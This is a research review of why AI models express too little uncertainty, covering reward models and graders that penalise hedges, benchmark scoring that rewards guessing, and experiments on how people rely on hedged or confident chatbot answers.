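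Confident source text can't fully explain why models sound sure, because base models hedge. Zhou and colleagues gave the prompts from their 2023 audit to earlier versions of the same models. In the GPT-3 family, they compared a base model, a version tuned on example answers, and a version also trained on human ratings. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, and the third did the opposite. LLaMA-2 base models and their chat versions differed in the same way overall. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that numerical confidence was also more inflated after training on human ratings.

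These before-and-after comparisons suggest when the change happened but don't isolate its cause. OpenAI may have changed other things between versions, and Meta had tuned the LLaMA-2 chat models on both examples and ratings. Most of the prompts also asked for epistemic markers, so the comparisons provide little evidence of how often each version would have answered without them if not prompted to use them.

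### What raters chose

Raters may have taught the models to avoid hedges by choosing answers without them. Zhou and colleagues checked four public datasets of paired texts, in which one text in each pair was chosen and the other rejected. The last column of this table follows from the other two.

| Text contains | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often such a text was the chosen one |
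|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| A strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

Both figures in the last column would be about 50% if raters had ignored the markers, so the effect is small. Raters didn't favour strengtheners either. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty. The data fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because the hedged texts may have had worse content. Models hedge somewhat more when they are wrong, so a rater who cared only about content would still reject hedged answers more often. One of the four datasets is also synthetic.

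### Reward models

People can't rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate each answer. The reward model scores the answers, and the first model learns to write ones that score highly.

Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on those four datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, with answers phrased in 30 common ways, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

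Only the differences between these scores matter. Under the formula that developers commonly use to train reward models, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If this model follows that formula, a gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording means a 99.7% chance that the rater prefers the plain one. The real raters had only leaned slightly that way, so the reward model may have greatly exaggerated their preference. But short phrases such as "I think it's" are unlike the longer texts it was trained on, and its scores for them may be erratic.

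An assistant that learned from these scores would tend to drop both hedges and strengtheners. If a prompt required one, it would choose a strengthener. The assistants in the 2023 audit behaved roughly this way.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time. They took right and wrong answers to the same questions and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some. A sensible reward model would rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right one, a hedged wrong one and an unhedged wrong one.

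Hedging the right answer made the reward models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to score it above an unhedged wrong one. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model to 30.6 for a small Skywork model. On school maths questions, the top-ranked model scored the hedged right answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the unhedged one higher more than 99% of the time. A few results showed the opposite preference, such as on one set of trivia questions, where another model scored hedged wrong answers above unhedged wrong ones 63% of the time.

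The penalty hardly depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On a broad set of exam questions, the top-ranked model favoured plain wording for the right answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 98.6% when it hadn't.

Because only the wording changed, the hedges themselves must have lowered the scores. Fein and colleagues also removed almost all of the penalty by deleting one pattern from the reward models' internal activations. The models remained about as good at picking the better answer on a general test, so the penalty doesn't seem necessary for judging quality. But Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant with these reward models, so the study doesn't show how much the penalty affects the answers that users read.

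### Language models as graders

Developers and researchers also use ordinary language models to grade answers, both for benchmarks and in place of human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges affect the grades. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions, added common hedges or strengtheners without changing the content, and gave the graders a reference answer for each question. The table shows how often four graders accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

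| Grader | Plain | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

The content was the same in each row, so the wording caused the differences. A grader could mistake the strong hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", for refusals. Larger models were generally less affected, though GPT-4o was a clear exception on this task.

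Hedges can reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama 3 70B as the grader, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to the stronger model's answers cut its win rate to 22.8%.

Nine people graded a sample of the same material with 87.3% accuracy for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. So people who have a reference answer seem able to ignore hedges. The raters in the preference datasets were choosing the better of two texts, so style could influence their judgments more.

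The preference for confident answers extends beyond factual questions. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models graded answers from job interviews, and every model tested gave hedged answers lower scores. Hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276.

### Right-or-wrong scoring

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks encourage models to guess. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected scores are

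$$\text{answering: } p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$
$$\text{“I don't know”: } 0$$

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that grading, a model scores higher on average by guessing, even if it is only 10% sure.

This explains why models answer when they should decline, but it doesn't directly explain why they avoid hedges. "I think it was 1869" is still an answer, and a grader that checks only the date will give it the same expected score, $p$, as it would without the hedge.

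It does cost something if the grader marks hedges down. In the test above, GPT-4o also accepted some of GPT-4's wrong answers: 17.9% of the plain ones and 11.4% of the hedged ones. If a model is right 60% of the time and GPT-4o grades it at those rates, its expected scores are

$$\text{plain: } 0.6 \times 0.927 + 0.4 \times 0.179 \approx 0.63$$
$$\text{hedged: } 0.6 \times 0.737 + 0.4 \times 0.114 \approx 0.49$$

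A developer who compared two otherwise identical models this way would pick the one that never hedged.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With $t$ = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2). An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p - 3(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75. This makes "I don't know" worthwhile when confidence is below the threshold, but still gives no credit for a well-placed hedge.

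In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive to guess on four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and gave no answer when its two attempts disagreed. Withholding these answers reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5 and from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under scoring that deducted a point for each wrong answer, withholding answers in this way raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

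The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise caution, but not that developers' use of those scores made today's models sound sure. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's online summary of the 2025 paper, states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

### Reasoning training

Developers now use the same scoring rule in training. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other as a standard choice for training models to reason. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this reward gives models an incentive to guess when they are uncertain.

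An automatic check of the final answer ignores hedges, so it is fairer to hedged answers than a reward model, but it also doesn't teach a model to hedge in the right places. The model's wording can then follow whatever style it picked up earlier. For example, the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested seem to have picked up a hesitant style from their training examples without the matching uncertainty.

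*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) provides more direct evidence that rewards affect how models express doubt. The researchers trained a model to add an "uncertain" marker to doubtful answers. In their first design, a right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 1 point with it, while a wrong answer lost 1 point without the marker and none with it. In the final design, they raised the reward for a right answer with the marker to 3.5 points and the penalty for a wrong answer without it to 2 points. They also added a penalty for overusing the marker.

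In the first design, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p$ points on average if marked and $5p - (1-p) = 6p - 1$ if unmarked, so the marker raises the expected score only when $p$ is below 20%. In the final design, the averages are $3.5p$ and $7p - 2$, so the marker raises the expected score whenever $p$ is below about 57%, ignoring the penalty for overuse.

| Training | Marker pays when chance of being right is below | Answers with the marker | Wrong answers with the marker |
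|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | – | 30.0% | 39.3% |
| First design | 20% | 40.0% | 61.2% |
| Final design | 57% | 57.5% | 76.0% |

The model used the marker more when the reward favored it more often. This is causal evidence, although the researchers changed several parts of the reward at once, and models may use an artificial marker differently from "I think".

Reasoning training can also preserve overconfidence from earlier stages. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often start this training with a narrow range of stated confidence. A model that almost always writes "95%" will rarely write "40%", so a reward for accurate confidence has few chances to reinforce the lower number. When the researchers widened the range before training, calibration and discrimination improved across 16 benchmarks.

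### Brevity and house style

Some hedges may disappear because developers want short answers. A system prompt that asks for concise replies could remove them, and so could training. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained not to favour length, penalise long answers. One scored a correct maths solution above a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct one was short, but only 56% of the time when it was padded to nearly three times the length.

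Length doesn't explain the penalty for hedges, though. Fein and colleagues added a hedge of only seven words, and the OpenAssistant reward model gave longer solutions much higher scores but still scored hedged ones lower.

Brevity also can't explain why models put hedges in the wrong places. Liu and Cohan told their models to answer briefly but to use a marker when uncertain, and the markers still did little to separate confident answers from doubtful ones.

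Developers can also choose a model's tone. Kalai and colleagues give the example of models that begin too many replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix this with a single test, because dropping the word doesn't affect other scores. A developer could presumably also make a model hedge more, but the model might lose points wherever graders mark hedges down.

Differences between models fit this explanation, but they are only correlations. For example, Gemma 4 hedges more of its wrong answers than Gemma 3, but Google could have caused this through new ratings, new example answers or a deliberate change of tone, and counting hedges doesn't show which.

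## Perception studies: what people infer from an ordinary AI answer

A model that sounds too sure does harm only if people believe it. To find out whether they do, some researchers have shown people AI answers and asked how likely each is to be right, or whether they would act on it. Others have studied users' replies to real chatbots.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States. In their first experiment, 122 of them each saw 40 questions with answers and ordinary explanations from one of three models, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered four-option exam questions in ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The table compares the AUC of the participants' estimates with that of the models' own token probabilities.

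| Model and questions | Model's own probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did little better than chance (0.5). The models' probabilities were a much better guide to which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to readers.

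Readers also overestimated how often the models got the exam questions right. This may be partly because the researchers spread the questions across the models' confidence levels, which brought in many hard ones. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%, so someone used to a chatbot doing better would naturally guess too high. The choice of questions could explain why estimates were too high overall, but not why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

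People who thought they knew a subject did not do clearly better. With GPT-3.5, participants who expected to get more than half of a subject's questions right had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The explanations differed somewhat from normal chatbot replies because the researchers had each model choose an answer, then asked it in a second prompt to explain that answer. They suspect that a model tends to write text supporting an answer it has already chosen, however low its confidence was. A model that reasons before it answers might show more doubt.

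All three models are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so a reader who believes nearly everything will be wrong less often. But the remaining mistakes may be no easier to spot.

### Length and wording

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations in nine versions. The models wrote them to sound "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to be long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or a single sentence with no reasons.

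The wording changed perceived confidence in the expected order for all three models, but length also affected it. People believed short explanations more than bare sentences, and long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them judge the answers. Their average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare sentences. Both were lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so "I am sure" came with weak answers as often as with strong ones.

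A user who asks a chatbot for more detail may become more convinced of its answer without learning anything about whether the answer is right.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording did match the model's confidence. They divided the model's answers into low, medium and high confidence, and kept only the responses in which a participant had happened to see the matching wording. If the model had low confidence in an answer, for example, they kept the responses to "I am not sure". In these responses, perceived confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment.

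UC Irvine (2025), the lead author's university, announced that AI tools could be trained, with some tweaks, to help users in this way. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Such a model could bring a larger benefit, since regular users could learn to trust its wording, as people did in the repeated games with feedback that Zhou and colleagues ran.

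Better judgement didn't lead to better answers, though. After rating each exam answer, participants gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Overall, they scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52%, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%. Their accuracy was no higher when the wording matched the model's confidence. They could better tell which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace them. Someone who can look things up could make more use of the same hedge.

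### The opening words alone

Readers can judge an explanation by its reasons, length and style as well as its epistemic markers. Zhou and colleagues isolated the markers. They showed 25 Americans 106 questions about the capitals of little-known countries, with only the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". Without seeing the answer, participants chose whether to rely on it or look it up themselves later.

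They relied on plain statements 86.3% of the time and on strengthened ones 89.4% of the time, but on hedged ones only 9.5% of the time. So a plain statement had almost the same effect as "I'm sure", as the theory of conversation predicts. The hedged group consisted mostly of strong hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and milder phrases fell in between:

| Start of the reply | Share of people who relied on it |
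|---|---|
| I know it's | 100% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| It is likely it's | 68% |
| I believe it's | 64% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| It is probable it's | 24% |
| It is possible it's | 20% |
| Maybe it's | 16% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |

With 25 people, each person counts for 4 percentage points, so small differences mean little. "It's very likely it's" scored 56%, below "likely", probably by chance. The gap between "likely" (17 people) and "probable" (6 people) is harder to dismiss. The American and British intelligence scales treat those two words as synonyms.

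The task probably exaggerates how much people infer from a missing hedge. Participants saw plain statements mixed in with dozens of hedged ones, so the lack of a hedge stood out. A chatbot that almost never hedges gives its users no such contrast, though they may still believe its plain statements out of habit or general trust in the chatbot. Participants also didn't have to look answers up, only say that they would.

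### The same phrase in different settings

In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of game to test whether the setting changes how people respond to a phrase, in three experiments with 50 new participants each.

In an experiment that varied the subject of the questions, participants relied on a moderate phrase such as "I believe it's" about 59% of the time in mathematics and algebra, compared with 50% in law and 51% in religion. They relied on hedged replies 15% of the time in mathematics and 7% in law. The researchers suggest this is because people think of computers as good at calculation. The extra trust may be justified if a model is better at mathematics than at law, but the experiment didn't test that.

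Another experiment compared a confident agent, which used strengtheners and moderate phrases, with a hesitant one, which used moderate phrases and hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57% when they came from the hesitant one. For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference was about 20%. The phrase sounds more confident from an agent that usually hedges than from one that usually sounds certain. But people thought the hesitant agent was less competent, and only 40% would have chosen to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident one. A developer that makes a model hedge more could therefore lose users even if the hedges are accurate.

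The last experiment added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of one agent's replies. The greetings made the agent seem much warmer and slightly more competent, but raised reliance by only about 1.7%. Reliance differed by 30% between people who saw the agent as more competent and those who saw it as less so, but this is a correlation, and some people may have rated the agent as competent because they had already chosen to rely on it.

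The smaller differences in these experiments are less certain than they look. The significance test reported for the comparison of the two agents appears to count 1,000 random resamples of the data as separate observations. Almost any difference would be significant under such a test, however few people took part, so a 5-point gap among 50 people is only suggestive.

### The same phrase in different languages

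Rathi and colleagues extended the game to other languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. Because the same people judged both languages, differences between the two can't come from differences between groups. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it.

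They then multiplied the rate at which people relied on strengthened answers by the share of GPT-4o's strengthened answers that were wrong, to roughly estimate the chance that someone relies on a wrong one.

| Language | Reliance on strengtheners | Strengthened answers that were wrong | Chance of relying on a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
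| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

People relied more on answers containing every kind of epistemic marker, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o also hedges more often in Japanese, but users appear to discount the hedges as normal politeness. Translating a warning word for word may therefore weaken it.

The last column is based on the assumptions that reliance on replies about capital cities can be combined with error rates on exam questions, and that people would rely on right and wrong answers equally often. The second assumption is only slightly pessimistic if readers are as poor at telling right answers from wrong ones as Steyvers and colleagues found.

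The English figure of 66% is also well below the 89% in the earlier control task, although both tasks used difficult geography questions. The participants, the phrases and the mix of phrases all differed, so neither figure is a fixed rate at which people believe a confident chatbot.

### What users write back

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users respond to chatbot answers in real conversations, where nobody asks them to judge an answer. They collected 489,283 answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two public collections. One contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity shared publicly, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to let researchers use.

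A language model sorted the users' messages. In 368,644 pairs, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. Users checked the answer ("Are you sure?") or challenged it ("The notice says Monday") in 28.7% of these pairs. In the rest they carried on, which Biswas and Lin call accepting.

How often users questioned answers depended on the task. Among conversations with at least five exchanges, Biswas and Lin picked out the tenth with the most questioning, in which users checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers. These made up 14.0% of conversations about technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. This may be because faulty code soon fails, while a reworded paragraph has no right answer to check it against.

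After challenging one answer, users challenged the next 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. Most of this difference remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the messages within each conversation, which means that some conversations are more argumentative than others throughout.

The chatbots' wording made little difference to how users reacted. After allowing for topic, model, answer length and other factors, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of users who checked an answer to users who accepted it was 10% higher when the answer was hedged. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. For example, if 10 users checked for every 100 who accepted unhedged answers, about 11 would check for every 100 who accepted hedged ones. Hedges, strengtheners, links and other features of the answer predicted the user's reaction with an average AUC of 0.55, where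 0.5 is chance. The topic, type of request and position in the conversation predicted it slightly better, at 0.59.

Answers can also sound more confident by mentioning sources that readers can't see. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because in a hand check of about 20 answers flagged as citing an authority, a third didn't cite one, and the collections may have lost some links that users saw.

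### Why people say they check

Chat records don't show why a user questioned an answer. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, with open questions. Among those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% selectively and 11% never.

About a quarter of respondents said that whether they checked an answer depended on the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but trusted it only 70–80% when it had to be correct. Others checked when they didn't know the subject or when an answer seemed strange. One respondent combined all three, saying they were more likely to check the worse the consequences of an error, the less they knew, and the more illogical the answer looked. This is close to the rule that a reader should check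 when the expected loss from an error outweighs the effort of checking.

People who check only the answers that seem strange will miss plausible errors. Of the respondents, 14% weren't sure whether they had ever come across a false answer.

Hedges don't appear among the reasons that Ryser and colleagues report, though some respondents asked for a probability score. This may be because the chatbots they used rarely hedged. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) added uncertainty cues to answers in an experiment, and participants said the cues made them slow down and cross-check. They also mentioned complex questions, inconsistent reasoning and broken links. Some found markings on individual words a useful guide to where to look, while others called them "visual noise".

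Warren and colleagues' eight interviewees also said they would use confidence indicators to decide when to verify an answer. They found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable. They considered high confidence in a wrong answer much worse, and said it would discourage them from using the chatbot again. If they behave as they predict, they will lose trust in a chatbot that overstates its confidence, but only when they discover the error.

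People may overstate how carefully they check AI answers. Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said they always verified answers, then admitted to accepting the chatbot's summaries uncritically. The researchers also cite a survey by the consultancy EY in which only 27% of Germans said they checked AI-generated content.

### Why experiments and chat records disagree

In the control task, a strong hedge cut reliance from 86% to about 10%, while in the chat records users checked hedged answers only slightly more than other answers. Both results could be right, because reliance and checking are different behaviours.

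Zhou and colleagues gave people a single cue and a button for looking the answer up. Because they controlled the wording, they can attribute the difference in responses to it, but only for people with no other information and nothing at stake. Chatbot users can read the whole answer, often know something about the subject, and may not notice a "might" in the middle of a long reply.

Biswas and Lin's records come from people using a chatbot for real purposes, but they show only the checks users made inside the chat. A user who reads "I'm not sure" may sensibly look elsewhere, because the same chatbot may repeat its mistake. If a hedge led 30 more users in 100 to search the web and one more to ask "Are you sure?", the records would show only the one who asked. They also leave out users who read an answer and closed the window, and they don't show which answers were wrong, so Biswas and Lin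 can't tell whether the answers users questioned were the wrong ones.

The records also can't show whether hedges cause users to check answers. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, where users might have checked the answer anyway, so even the small association could overstate the effect of the wording. The records also miss outside checks, which lowers the estimate, and these data can't show which error is larger. A chatbot company could test whether hedges cause checking by randomly varying the hedges in its answers and recording whether users open a source.

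## Decision experiments: how stated uncertainty changes reliance

In an experiment, unlike in chat records, researchers choose which answers include a hedge, so they can attribute a difference in people's behaviour to the wording. Most of these experiments are quizzes in which people see an AI's answers and then give their own.

### Three possible effects

Signs of doubt can make people rely less on the AI overall, so that they accept fewer of both its right and wrong answers. They can make people rely on it more selectively, accepting fewer wrong answers but about as many right ones. They can also improve people's decisions, so that more of their final answers are right.

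One of these effects can occur without the others. Suppose an AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and users accept a share $R$ of its right answers and a share $W$ of its wrong ones. A user who rejects a right answer ends up wrong. A user who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one, and $q$ is the chance that she does. The share of final answers that are right is

$$aR + (1-a)(1-W)\,q$$

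The table uses invented rates for an AI that is right half the time. On a yes-or-no question, $q$ is 100% because a person who rejects a wrong "yes" can only answer "no". On the harder questions in the last column, $q$ is 40%.

| Effect of the hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy, yes-or-no questions | Final accuracy, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
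| Less reliance overall | 70% | 40% | 65% | 47% |
| Better-targeted reliance | 80% | 40% | 70% | 52% |

On the harder questions, relying less overall lowers users' scores, because they reject correct answers that they can't replace with correct answers of their own. Better-targeted reliance raises scores there by only 2 points, which an experiment can easily miss. If two groups of 100 people answer two questions each, chance alone will typically shift the difference between their scores by about 5 points.

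### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine whose text came from Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers chose four questions that Copilot got right and four that it got wrong.

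In one of the AI groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
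|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

(The figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last two columns don't average exactly to the overall score.)

Participants who never saw the AI's answers still matched them 58.4% of the time, so agreement overstates reliance. Seeing unhedged answers raised agreement by 22.5 points, and first-person hedges reduced that increase by about 6 points. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

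First-person hedges also seem to have made reliance better targeted. People did much better on the questions the AI got wrong and no worse on the ones it got right, although Kim and colleagues did this analysis after the fact. The hedges were placed at random, so people couldn't have used them to identify wrong answers, and the improvement probably came from checking. Participants in that group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. A badly placed hedge can therefore help someone who has a good way of checking.

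First-person hedges also raised accuracy by about 9 points, almost to the level of the group without AI. The group without AI was the most accurate, searched the internet for 93% of its answers, and took less time per question than the group that saw unhedged answers. However, the AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often, and doubting it would help less if it were right more often.

The impersonal group shows how much. A hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, a gain of 15.2 points. A hedge on a right answer lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1%, a loss of 11.7 points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the hedge helps on average only when

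$$15.2\,(1-p) > 11.7\,p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 0.57.$$

The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a limit of about 70%. Both limits are rough, but they suggest that hedging an answer that is 90% likely to be right would have made these participants less accurate.

People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges and 3.36 for those who saw impersonal ones. This may be because more of them attributed the uncertainty to the AI itself. When asked when and why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of them pointed to the AI's limits, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. That group, who read "It's not clear," more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

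### A disclaimer, highlights and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three other ways of getting people to think more carefully about AI advice. Their 400 American participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT (the American law-school entrance test) and estimated the number of beans in two jars from photographs, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers mixed good and bad advice at random.

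One group saw the plain advice. A second group also saw a sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw the advice with highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. The last group saw the advice without the final answer, so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, they knew what each person thought before seeing the advice, so they could limit their analysis to cases where the advice contradicted that initial view. Their main measure was the rate at which people adopted good advice divided by the rate at which they adopted bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed bad advice as readily as good. On the LSAT questions, switching from one wrong answer to another counted as over-reliance.

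Only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly, and only on the LSAT questions; nothing improved it on the bean jars. The highlights and the missing answer made people more likely to keep their own answer when the advice was bad, but apparently also when it was good. Participants also took significantly longer when the answer was missing.

The ratio can rise even when decisions get worse. In the invented example above, relying less overall raises the ratio from 80/50 = 1.6 to 70/40 = 1.75, while accuracy on the harder questions falls from 50% to 47%. The disclaimer's success also depends on only two LSAT questions, so it might not carry over to others. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may also stop noticing a fixed warning.

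None of the three changes made final answers more accurate than plain advice did. Across the groups, advice raised LSAT accuracy from 36% to 46%. Accuracy would have reached 62% if participants had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it. Participants tended to gain more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after deciding correctly.

### Marking the doubtful part

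When one part of a long answer is weak, a single hedge at the start can't show which part. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reports a study in which 192 Americans, nearly all with degrees, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into reasoning steps, with a percentage on each. The last group saw individual words shaded red, darker for more uncertainty.

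| Where the marks were | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Final accuracy | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Single words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

Marking single words made people agree with the AI more, by about 6 points whether its answer was right or wrong. Since the AI was right half the time, the effects on accuracy cancelled out. People possibly agreed more because a few red words made the unmarked ones seem reliable. Bo and colleagues found the opposite tendency with similar highlights, but their participants had already committed to their own answer.

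Marks on reasoning steps left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People who saw the marks clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who didn't, and ran a web search on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a way of checking the answer. A display that explains where the AI is unsure could lead people to skip looking elsewhere, even though the percentages in the diagram came from the same model as the answer.

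People who saw the bar for the whole answer reported searching the internet for 51% of the AI's wrong answers and 40% of its right ones, which suggests they may have targeted their checking better. But they were no better at deciding which answers to accept, and their final accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower than that of the other groups.

The study used a different measure and display for each kind of mark, so its results can't isolate the effect of how finely an answer is marked. The word marks came from token probabilities, while the other percentages were the model's stated confidence. The researchers also left overconfident numbers uncorrected, to match what current systems would show. Better-calibrated numbers might have helped more, since some participants noticed that the stated certainty didn't match the quality of the answers.

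### Percentages, labels and bubbles

The largest comparison of formats measured impressions, not decisions. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a phone chat about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it carried one of these additions or none at all:

- a label reading high or low confidence
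- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- a speech bubble with the high or low rating
- icons showing sources
- source icons with confidence worded into the answer, such as "Plant experts agree"

Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5, and that of answers marked as low confidence 3.62. The difference was small, even though the signals were as far apart as 85% and 30%, and it did not depend on the format. Percentages led to slightly lower trust than labels or source icons, although most of the eight people Warren and colleagues had interviewed earlier preferred percentages. Many ratings did not differ from those for answers with nothing added.

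The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the format no longer made a difference to trust. Trust rose by about half a point out of 5 when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points when it was wrong, and it fell further when the wrong answer had been given with high confidence. People therefore seem to punish confident errors, as the interviewees had predicted, but only once they are told about the error.

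Participants in this experiment did not have to act on an answer, so they had little reason to study the label. The small effects could mean that formats matter little, or that people ignore them when nothing depends on the answer. They do suggest that developers should not expect much to change just from choosing between a percentage and a label.

### Why better decisions are rarer

To make a better decision, a user has to notice that the AI's answer is wrong and then find a better one. Stated uncertainty helps mainly with noticing the error.

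With yes-or-no questions, noticing that an answer is wrong is enough to correct it. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and their accuracy rose. The participants who saw marks on answers, steps or words could search too, but many didn't succeed. One reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

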